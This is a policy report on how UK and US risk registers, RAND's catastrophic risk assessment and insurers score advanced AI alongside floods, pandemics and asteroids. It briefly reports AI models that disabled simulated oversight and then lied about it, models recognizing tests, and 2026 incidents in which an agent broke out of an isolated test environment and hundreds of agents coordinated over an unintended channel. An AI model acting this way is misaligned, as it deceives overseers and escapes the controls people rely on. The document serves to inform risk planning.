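# How National Risk Registers, Companies and Insurers Assess Transformative AI

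## How risk registers work and what transformative AI asks of them

A risk register is a maintained list of risks, each with a description, a score, an owner and planned responses. Some registers are spreadsheets in one project office and others are the public part of a state's security planning, but their fields are much the same. The IADC Lexicon's *Risk Register*, an oil-industry glossary entry that collects definitions from international standards, includes fields for the action to take, the party responsible, a due date and the status of the work. Governments, companies and insurers all keep risk registers, and they now have to decide whether to give advanced artificial intelligence (AI) its own entry, mention it under other entries, or leave it out.

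### Who keeps a register, and why

A national risk assessment identifies and scores the most serious risks to a country so that its government can plan for emergencies. The government often publishes the results as a risk register. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal security assessment, written for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organizations. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, explains that officials choose a representative set of risks rather than trying to capture every one, and use it to plan for consequences that many risks share. For example, a town that can shelter ten thousand people after a flood can also shelter them after a chemical fire. A risk's absence from the register therefore does not mean that officials consider it small.

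A company keeps a risk register to protect its own objectives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the standard definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A wholesaler with a warehouse by a river will record the spoiled stock, late deliveries and higher insurance bill that a flood could cause. Flooded homes across the road are a disaster for the town, but they enter the register only if they also hurt the wholesaler's business. Enterprise risk management is the whole system for identifying, scoring and treating risks to an organization's objectives. *Risk management* (2018), a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes it as a cycle: agree on scope and criteria, identify risks, analyze and evaluate them, choose a treatment, then monitor and review.

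Insurers usually start setting a premium from the expected loss, which is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the size of its loss, added together. Suppose a house has a 1 percent chance each year of a flood that costs £50,000 to repair, and a 0.1 percent chance of one that costs £300,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × 50,000 + 0.001 × 300,000, or £800 a year, and the premium has to cover that plus expenses and a margin. The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defense, makes a similar calculation for the whole of England in *Estimating potential economic costs of flooding* (2026), which uses simulated floods, from the frequent to the rare and extreme, to estimate an average yearly cost. When insurers can estimate neither the probability nor the loss, they can still monitor the risk through emerging-risk lists, which are periodic lists of new or changing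 risks that may produce claims they cannot yet price.

### From a river flood to a square on a grid

The British entry for river flooding shows how officials add a risk to a register. They first ask departments, scientists, industry and academics what could go wrong. A department or agency then takes ownership of each risk, which means it scores the risk and is accountable for the result.

"Flooding" is too vague to score because it covers anything from a wet cellar to a city under water, so the risk's owner writes a specific scenario. The Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding* describes two weeks of rain over a large urban area and a flood that arrives at night. Rivers overtop the defenses, banks give way, people die, many need evacuation, and homes lose electricity and telecoms for days or weeks. This is a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of a risk after planners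 exclude highly unlikely extremes. Officials also sketch a milder version with fewer breaches, and a harsher one in which severe surface-water flooding hits ground that is already saturated.

The owner also needs a time horizon, the period over which to judge likelihood. Britain uses five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious acts. This looks like a clerical choice, but it changes the answer a good deal. If an event has the same independent chance *p* of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Applied to the annual cut-offs in the UK government's *Risk of Flooding from Rivers and Sea*, a national map of flood likelihood, the formula gives:

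| Annual chance of flood | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 6.6% | 15.6% | 63.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 26.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

With scenario and horizon fixed, the owner scores likelihood and impact, in Britain from 1 to 5 each. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), river flooding has a likelihood of 1 to 5 percent and an impact of 4, one step below "catastrophic". A flood with an annual chance of 1 in 100 would just fit that likelihood band. Over thirty years the same flood would land in the highest band, above 25 percent, though nothing about the river had changed. (The map describes single locations and the register a national scenario, so the comparison concerns only the arithmetic.)

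The two scores place the risk in a square on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and impact bands along the other. The grid loses some detail, but planners can see at once that a pandemic scores higher than river flooding on both likelihood and impact. Local planners do the same for their own area. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), the grid for one English county, gives river flooding the same two scores as the national register.

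The remaining part is the response. For a river flood, forecasters aim to give at least three days' warning. The Environment Agency leads preparation and response, local crews have temporary barriers and mobile pumps, and more than 100 specialist rescue teams are ready to deploy. The Cabinet Office expects recovery to take more than two years. These plans are fairly concrete because Britain has had many floods and planners know what people need in one.

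### Acute risks, chronic risks and drivers

An acute risk, such as a flood, is a discrete event that calls for an emergency response. A chronic risk is a continuing challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life over years. One example is antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. According to the Cabinet Office, it causes almost 1.3 million deaths a year worldwide, but there is no single day when anyone would declare an emergency. Officials struggle to assign a likelihood to such a risk because it is already happening. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 chronic risks including AI, replaces probabilistic scoring with scenarios and maps of how one risk contributes to another.

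Those maps matter because chronic risks make acute ones worse. Climate change makes floods more frequent, and a planner can account for that by raising the flood score without adding a separate entry for climate change. A planner can also treat AI as a driver of existing risks, keeping the same list of entries and assessing how much AI helps a fraudster, a hacker or someone trying to build a biological weapon. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* took roughly this view, predicting that generative AI would amplify existing risks more than it created new ones.

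The alternative is to treat AI as a risk in itself, with its own scenario, owner and response, but the register may then count the same AI-assisted cyber attack twice. If AI is treated only as a driver of other risks, the cyber team looks at cyber attacks and the health team at pathogens, and it may be nobody's job to add up the total. The driver approach also requires an existing entry for AI to affect, so where the danger is that an AI system itself escapes human control, the register may have no score to raise.

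### Transformative AI and the harms it could bring

Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The definition is based on effects, so it fits any technical design, and it covers both good and bad outcomes. It is unclear whether such systems will arrive within the period a typical register covers, and governments have begun to plan for that uncertainty. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the path of AI as highly uncertain and sets out five scenarios. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), these range from slower progress and less disruption than expected to a take-off with strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks".

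The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest official survey of the harms AI could cause. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations advised on it. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different kinds of task, and sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use covers scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Some of this is well documented. In one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Systemic risks come from wide deployment and can arise without an attacker or a fault. Bengio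 and colleagues discuss the labor market, citing an estimate that AI could affect tasks in about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies. They also discuss human autonomy, where early evidence links reliance on AI tools to weaker critical thinking. A register-keeper would recognize both categories, because misuse resembles existing terrorist and cyber entries and a slow shift in employment looks like a chronic risk.

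Malfunctions are more varied, ranging from mild reliability failures, such as fabricated information and faulty code, to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, and distinguish it from the passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Chin makes a related distinction between sudden and gradual loss of control. In a register, the sudden kind would look like an acute risk and the gradual kind like a chronic one, so the choice of list depends on which kind the assessor has in mind.

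Two terms describe the largest of these outcomes. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would harm or set back human civilization worldwide. Chin gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples of the scale. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, and some authors also include the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider extinction through loss of control plausible. Others reject this because they expect either that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

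Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires three conditions. AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They must also tend to use those capabilities harmfully, either because someone directs them to or because training has given them unintended goals. And people must deploy them with enough access and permissions to do damage. Evidence on capabilities is partial. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. They also found that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust.

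The probability of loss of control in a given period is the chance that the capabilities arrive, times the chance that a capable system has the propensity, times the chance that somebody deploys such a system in the wrong place. Suppose one analyst puts each of these three chances at 10 percent and another puts each at 90 percent. Their results are 0.1 percent and 73 percent, which fall in the lowest and highest likelihood bands on the British scale. Bengio and colleagues give no figures of their own. These are invented to show how ordinary disagreement about each step can leave an assessor with no usable score. This is called deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them.

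### Four features that make the scoring awkward

Loss of control and the other extreme outcomes of transformative AI have no past cases from which to estimate their frequency. They cross borders, may change quickly and may be irreversible. Other risks have one or two of these four features.

Like loss of control over AI, rare floods are missing from the historical record in most places, the Environment Agency points out, so its analysts simulate them. They can check their models against the smaller floods that do occur, and they broadly agree on how water behaves. Nobody has an equivalent model of loss of control, so assessors must rely on expert judgment, and the experts are split. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because measures taken early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. AI developers have largely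 relied instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger required safeguards.

Flood risk changes slowly. The number of properties at risk in England could rise from 6.3 million today to 8 million by 2050, an increase of about 27 percent. Bengio and colleagues cite a measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, which has doubled on average every seven months since 2019. If that pace held, task length would grow about 11-fold in two years and about 380-fold in five. The trend may well speed up or slow down, but anyone who scores AI risk over five years is still mostly scoring systems that do not exist yet.

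Governments also compile national registers on the assumption that a country can do something about the risks listed. Britain can raise its own river banks, but it has much less say over a model that a company trains abroad and people use everywhere. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them. The harm is also hard to contain within a border, yet the Cabinet Office's method for the 2023 register concentrated on domestic harm, even from events overseas. That is sensible for a body that plans for domestic emergencies, but it leaves most of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe out of the score. Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale when the harm falls on people who are neither their customers nor their staff.

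People eventually recover from even the severe flood in the British register. They rebuild, though some have injuries that last for years, and planners correct the entry based on what went wrong. Loss of control is, by definition, very hard or impossible to reverse, and after an extinction nobody would be left to correct anything. Expected loss also becomes hard to calculate, because the loss would have to include the future that never happened, and there is no agreed way to put a number on that.

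## The United Kingdom: AI as a chronic risk

The 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions of the British register mention AI, but none gives it a score. Officials class AI as a chronic risk and describe it in a separate analysis. The register itself mentions AI mainly as something that makes cyber attacks easier. The government also keeps a register devoted to AI, which does include loss of control, but has apparently never published it.

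### Three editions without a score

AI first appeared in the UK government's *National Risk Register* in the 2023 edition, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. A short passage described AI's effects across chronic and acute risks, giving misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples, but included no scenario or estimate of likelihood or impact. The edition was otherwise unusually open, because it was the first that officials based directly on the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the register.

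AI got no score because the Cabinet Office had left out every chronic risk. It reasoned that the people who use the register plan for emergencies, and that slow problems needed a separate process, which the government was then setting up. Officials had earlier tried to score chronic risks alongside the others. In guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, they told risk owners to write the scenario for a chronic risk, such as modern slavery, as an increase or decrease over a stated period. The scorer would then judge how likely a particular rise in slavery was, because slavery already existed. This method would work well enough for AI-assisted fraud, but it works badly for loss of control because there is hardly any present level from which to measure a rise.

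The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) covered chronic risks in a short section at the end of its chapter on method. AI was among them, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Cabinet Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026). The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covered them more fully.

The current edition dates from 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and linked these attacks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. Another new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike and had nothing to do with AI. According to the UK government's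 guide to the edition, AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people attempt them. The guide also lists AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

The 2026 edition connects AI with more entries than before, but AI still has no entry of its own. The edition includes no government estimate of the chance of a serious AI accident in the next five years.

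### How the 2026 register scores a risk

The register contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, 95 in all. It scores likelihood and impact independently, so the likelihood and impact levels in each row below do not correspond to each other.

| Score | Likelihood within the time horizon | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
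| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The thresholds for deaths and costs come from the 2023 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same upper limits of 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions for a "moderate" risk in 2026. Officials consider deaths and costs as part of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the overall score, so an event that killed nobody could still rank high if it did enough damage to essential services.

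The UK government assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, explaining that malicious threats can change much more quickly. AI can also change quickly, but the assessment period depends only on intent. The government would assess a terrorist's use of an AI model over two years, but an AI system that accidentally escaped its developer's control would presumably count as non-malicious and be assessed over five, even though the technology changes at the same pace in both cases.

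The remaining rule concerns the reasonable worst-case scenario, which the pandemic entry illustrates. Officials assume an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population, rate the impact as catastrophic and put the likelihood at 5 to 25 percent. They accept that a real pandemic could be worse, but the scenario gives hospitals and employers something definite to plan for, and a deadlier disease would add little to those plans.

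Under the rule, an official could easily write a scenario in which a faulty AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, shuts down the computers of several hospitals for a week. It is less clear whether loss of control on a national or global scale is one of the "highly unlikely extremes" that the rule excludes. The lowest likelihood band shows that improbable events can qualify, but somebody has to decide before any scoring starts whether this one is too improbable, and experts dispute how likely it is.

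### What the Chronic Risks Analysis contains on AI

The Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 came from the separate process that the Cabinet Office had promised two years earlier. The Cabinet Office wrote it with the Government Office for Science. The two departments concluded that "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" are less effective for systemic, long-lasting risks, so they used foresight methods instead. For each risk, the team gathered published evidence and had officials and academics challenge it. They then ran workshops or reused existing government scenarios to imagine how the risk might develop. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect one another.

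The UK government advises organizations to pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which the risks combine. In one worked example, which covers AI, cyber security and skills shortages, attackers use AI to design better ransomware, and firms try to hire more defenders but can't find enough. Participants trace the consequences two to three, three to five, and five to twenty years ahead, then choose three interventions to work on first. The exercise looks much further ahead than the register, but it produces no number for comparing these risks with a flood or a pandemic.

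The document has four pages on AI. They focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and begin with how it developed and what it can do. The evidence section covers biased outputs, data poisoning (in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data), privacy, copyright, disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse. The pages also discuss the economy at length, including that workers in finance and insurance are especially exposed to automation and that the state will collect less income tax if fewer people have jobs.

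The forward-looking part separates near-term risks from longer-term uncertainties. In the near term, AI-made disinformation could reduce trust in government and the media, and open models could help less sophisticated criminals. Over the longer term, it is unclear how many jobs AI will destroy or create, and an arms race between countries could make international agreement on misuse harder. A diagram links AI to seven other risks. The two acute ones are a cyber attack and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where the concern is that frontier AI may help to design a bioweapon.

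None of the four pages mentions loss of control. The nearest passages are a remark that AI's progress may outpace safety measures and a reference to "serious and novel security risks". The analysis also doesn't cover an AI system that pursues a goal nobody intended, or an accident involving many AI agents. Yet the idea of losing control was known in government. The analysis lists the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, among existing mitigations, and the institute studies loss of control. In a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords quoted the institute's warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". The analysis may have left the subject out because a sudden loss of control would not be a chronic risk, but the acute register has no entry for it either.

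Age is another weakness. The entry gives a figure from 2023 that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which would be an eight- to sixteenfold increase over a year. The document describes itself as a snapshot, and its foreword promises a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. Such a gap is no great problem for demographic change, but an AI entry could be badly out of date within months, based on the document's own figure for computing power.

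In April 2026, four members of Parliament (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asked the government to give Parliament and the public the analysis behind its handling of chronic technology risks, including AI and end-to-end encryption. The Chronic Risks Analysis names end-to-end encryption but does not assess it because officials were still reviewing it.

### A separate register for AI

The government records loss-of-control scenarios in the AI risk register of the former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next national register would include such scenarios. Jarvis replied on 25 February but did not say whether it would. The minister wrote that the national register contains the scenarios most suitable for emergency preparedness, and that AI appears there as a chronic risk. The department's AI register covers "the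 full spectrum of AI risks" to national security, defence, the economy and society. The July edition of the national register did not include a loss-of-control scenario.

The science department created this register in 2023 and gave it to a team called the Central AI Risk Function. Early in 2024 a member of Parliament asked how many risks it contained. The department's reply, which Parallel Parliament (2024) reproduces, gave no number but promised that publication would begin that spring. The promise had become vaguer by December, after a general election in July, when Vallance (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the House of Lords that the new government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on its understanding of AI risks. No published edition seems to have followed. Outsiders therefore know that loss of control is on the list, but not how officials describe it,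 what likelihood or impact they assign it, or which department would lead the response.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker could learn from an entry on AI-assisted bioweapons which defenses are weak. The national register also withholds some highly sensitive material. But the government elsewhere publishes a trimmed version of a classified assessment. It could presumably do the same here, and the 2024 promise suggests that officials once thought so.

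Responsibility for the AI register is also less clear than it was. The UK government's page *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* now records that the department has closed and that ministers split its work among three departments in 2026. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* reported that AI policy was going to the Cabinet Office. As late as September, though, the Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* still told civil servants to share their AI risks with the central team at the old department. If the AI register has moved with AI policy, the Cabinet Office now holds both it and the national register, which would make it easier to transfer a scenario from one to the other.

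In March, the minister Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress with "transformative impacts on society and national security". Asked the same day whether the department's risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, Narayan described the AI Security Institute's work but did not assess the modelling.

### What the critics asked for

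Objections to the British method predate its treatment of AI. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk planning argued in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that the assessment was too secretive and its two-year horizon too short. The committee also thought that a method built around separate events was poorly suited to slow risks and to risks that trigger one another. The government replied in March 2022 that it had already begun reviewing the method. The 2023 edition met part of the criticism by disclosing more and by assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years, but it still assessed malicious risks over two.

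The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, from July 2024, went further because it examined an actual failure. Britain had planned for an influenza pandemic but faced a coronavirus pandemic. The inquiry blamed, among other things, reliance on a single reasonable worst-case scenario and officials' habit of planning to cope with a disease's effects instead of preventing its spread. It recommended using a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, fully analysing how risks combine, considering long-term risks, and assessing the effects on vulnerable people.

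The government replied in January 2025, and several later changes correspond to these points. Officials published the Chronic Risks Analysis, set up an expert panel on vulnerability and now plan for a "disease X" of unknown type. Jarvis (2026) explained in *National Security* that policy makers are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at each update. The 2026 edition introduced a stricter requirement, under which risk owners "must also evidence" how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. The owner of the cyber entries, for example, must now address AI too.

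This rule is probably the most useful change so far for AI, because it makes the driver approach compulsory. But the guide does not show how much of any score comes from AI, so outsiders cannot check whether an owner took the duty seriously. Like any driver approach, the rule also does not cover loss of control, which has no acute entry. Officials still score each risk on its reasonable worst-case scenario. The inquiry's complaint about single scenarios may matter even more for AI than it did for disease, since planners have less idea which failure to expect.

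In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, argued that officials may overlook the sudden emergencies AI could cause if they classify it only as a chronic risk. Ministers have since replied in Parliament that the register exists to help people prepare, and the Cabinet Office calls it a planning tool rather than a prediction. This defense is reasonable, because a hospital without electricity needs the same generator whether a storm or an AI agent brought down the grid. On this view, a separate AI entry would add a cause to the list but hardly change the preparations.

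Events in the summer of 2026 cast some doubt on that view. In September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported them. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel nobody had meant to give them. The minister added that all of this happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented it. The incidents were far less serious than the outcomes the AI Security Institute has warned about, but they were discrete and called for a quick response, which is how the government defines an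 acute risk.

The government has started to plan for larger AI incidents. It has committed £115 million to two programs, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that ministers will consider protection against loss of control under a cyber security bill now before Parliament. It also warns that a major incident with AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that responding will take new expertise. If that is right, preparing for consequences common to many emergencies, for example by giving hospitals backup generators, will not be enough, because somebody will still have to find the agents and shut them down. Proposals for doing so already exist, and a scored entry in the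 risk register would at least make someone responsible for it.

### How quickly a cyber score can date

AI has entered the scored part of the register most clearly through cyber attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new July entries for attacks on data centers, water companies and police systems each have a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent over two years and a moderate impact. In the water scenario, an attacker plants destructive software in the systems that run a company's pumps and treatment works. The company can no longer see or control them, and recovery takes several months.

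The AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into and take over imitation company networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never compromised the network.

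The register came out in July, between those two results. AI could beat an easy network in April, and within five months of the register's publication it could beat the hardest one the institute had. Narayan cites the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete has doubled every five months since late 2024, with the newest models well above the trend. Even at the trend rate, task length would grow about 28-fold over the two years the cyber score covers.

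The tests don't establish whether the score itself is out of date. The institute switched off the models' safeguards and put no human defenders on the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An attack on a real water company also needs someone who wants to carry it out and has a capable model without working safeguards. Recent real incidents have been less dramatic than the tests. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them* (Hinton, 2026) summarizes the annual review of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency. In 88 percent of incidents at large organizations, the attackers got in by one of four familiar routes, such as phishing or misused accounts, and recent state-backed attacks relied mostly on exploiting known flaws.

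Officials nevertheless expect this to change within the period the score covers. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable* (Ingham, 2026) reported a blunter forecast in October. Neither warning translates directly into a score, because an attack that is certain to come could still fail or do less damage than the scenario assumes, and "inevitable" gives no date. Still, the warnings suggest a higher likelihood than the official one, which is between one in twenty and one in four.

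The likelihood band for a cyber attack has not changed in three years. Professional Security quoted the same 5 to 25 percent from the 2023 register, before any model could take over even the weakest test network. The scenarios are not identical, and better defenses may have offset better attackers. But a likelihood could rise from 6 to 24 percent without leaving the band, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that the danger has stayed the same.

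The July entry describes an attack on one water company, a scenario that may become outdated before the number does. If a capable attack costs a few hundred dollars and agents can work in parallel, an attacker could try many companies at once. Recovery would then be slower because the companies would all need the same specialists, so the impact would change as well as the likelihood.

The last three editions appeared about eighteen months apart, long enough for a quantity that doubles every five months to grow about twelvefold. Officials continually review the classified assessment, so they may already have rescored the cyber risks in light of the December result, but a water company that relies on the public edition cannot know whether they have.

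## The United States: a catastrophic risk assessment required by law

The United States has no public register like the British one, but since 2022 federal law has required an assessment of risks that could set back civilization or end it. RAND, a research organization, carried out the first assessment, which considers AI alongside nuclear war and asteroids over the next thirty years. It includes frequencies for asteroid impacts but no probability of its own for AI. The White House has since ordered a separate risk register for infrastructure and a system for testing AI models.

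### What the act requires

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defense bill. The original version assigned the risk assessment to the President, with support from a committee of agencies. The final act assigned it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

The act is now part of Title 6 of the United States Code. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of harm to civilization worldwide, and existential risk as the risk of human extinction only. If AI systems took control permanently but left people alive, that would be a global catastrophe under the act, but not an existential one.

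The act lists six examples: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies". It does not name AI, but RAND interpreted "emerging technologies" as AI and covered synthetic biology, the other obvious candidate, under pandemics.

The Secretary had to report to Congress within a year and must do so again every ten years. *Title 6* requires expert estimates of the total risk over the next thirty years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly within ten years. The Secretary must also list possible threats "including even those that may have very low likelihood". British officials exclude highly unlikely extremes before scoring risks and look two or five years ahead. American officials who expected transformative AI in 2040 would therefore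 have to consider it, but their British counterparts would not. However, the act requires estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", which is a large exception.

### How RAND combined consequences, probability and uncertainty

The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research center that RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed unclassified research on the six hazards. RAND announced the result in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) on 31 October 2024, ten months after the act's deadline for a report to Congress. The study's findings do not necessarily represent official policy.

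For each hazard, Willis and colleagues asked how it could lead to catastrophe, what the consequences would be, how they might change over the next decade and what anyone could do about them. They sorted consequences into four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and reduced human capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. The last two categories matter for AI because a society could lose control of its affairs without many deaths.

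The scale for deaths starts at "millions or fewer" and rises through tens and hundreds of millions to billions. Britain's highest impact band starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so the two scales hardly overlap. RAND's researchers assessed the other three categories by intensity, geographic extent and duration.

The assessment gives probabilities where the evidence allowed, but does not multiply them by consequences to produce a score. It argues that the evidence on several hazards was too thin, and that asking experts for numbers would not fix this for a risk as new as AI. It also argues that a single figure for processes as different as volcanoes and software would "submerge more information than it would reveal". The act calls for an estimate of total risk over thirty years, but the assessment does not list this among the tasks it took on.

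The researchers separately rated their confidence in how a hazard might lead to collapse or extinction as high, medium or low. They warned against reading low confidence as low probability, since low confidence means only that the current understanding could easily change.

Finally, they placed the hazards on a grid with geographic extent on one axis and quality of evidence on the other, where a risk matrix would show likelihood. For a well-understood regional hazard, such as a small asteroid, the government can start planning with the tools it has. For a global hazard with poor evidence, it first needs research and new institutions. The grid avoids false precision, but a budget official could not use it to decide whether AI deserves more money than asteroids.

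### Five routes from AI to catastrophe

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as a driver of other risks. They argue that AI has no physical effect of its own and does damage by making other dangers worse, either through malicious use or by influencing important systems in ways that conflict with human goals. They describe five ways this can happen.

The first is nuclear war. An AI system that launches a weapon by itself is the simplest case and, in their view, the least likely. More plausibly, an AI system would falsely report an incoming strike and a leader would order retaliation. A government might also start a war because it overestimated AI's ability to find and destroy all of an enemy's missiles.

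For pandemics, the concern is that AI could help someone design a pathogen. The main example comes from chemistry, where researchers changed the objective of an AI drug-discovery tool to reward toxicity and obtained designs for new chemical weapons. One of them said this was fairly easy to repeat, but that making the molecules would be another barrier. Turning a design into a working weapon is also a barrier in biology.

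An AI system could damage the environment if its objective leaves something out. For example, a system that maximizes farm output may speed up deforestation if its objective gives no value to forests. RAND's researchers consider AI about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, "which seems high as it is". This is the closest they come to their own estimate of likelihood for any of the five routes, but the likelihood of humans causing such a catastrophe is also unknown.

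The fourth route is the disruption of economies, governments and infrastructure. In 2012 a fault in new trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day, and AI could make such errors faster and larger. An attacker could also corrupt the data used to train a power plant's security system so that it misses a cyber attack. The researchers argue that whether such a failure became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and connected the affected systems were than on any revolutionary ability of the AI.

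The last route is human disempowerment, in which highly capable AI pursues its own goals and people cannot stop it. This corresponds to loss of control, which has no entry in the British register. RAND's researchers considered its likelihood over a century unknowable and found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within thirty years. They described such scenarios as thought exercises in philosophical circles. They were also unsure what a highly capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe.

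The assessment is less clear about the coming decade. A summary table lists AI risk as increasing because the technology is advancing and spreading, but according to the accompanying text, the uncertainty is too great to determine the change with any confidence. Both can be true if the direction of the change is clearer than its size, but a reader who saw only the table would think the assessment was more certain than it is.

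The assessment gave no overall probability of an AI catastrophe, calling it "deeply uncertain". It cited surveys of AI researchers and other experts, in which typical estimates of very bad outcomes ranged from 2 to 5 percent, but only as evidence of opinion in the field. It also considered the risk of nuclear war deeply uncertain, but included a table of other people's estimates, which ranged from negligible to over 80 percent for this century. It could have included a similar table for AI, but that would have been just as hard to use.

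### Asteroids and AI under the same law

The method works well for asteroids because craters record past impacts and telescopes can track the objects that might hit next. The table gives the chances of an impact over the act's thirty years, calculated from Willis and colleagues' average intervals between impacts with the same formula as for river floods.

| Event | Average interval | Chance within 30 years |
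|---|---|---|
| Impact of an object about 30 m wide, enough to destroy a city | 100 years | 26% |
| Impact of an object about 300 m wide, enough to destroy a country | 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Impact of an object about 3 km wide, with global devastation | 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supervolcano eruption | 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Catastrophe caused or enabled by AI | not estimated | not estimated |

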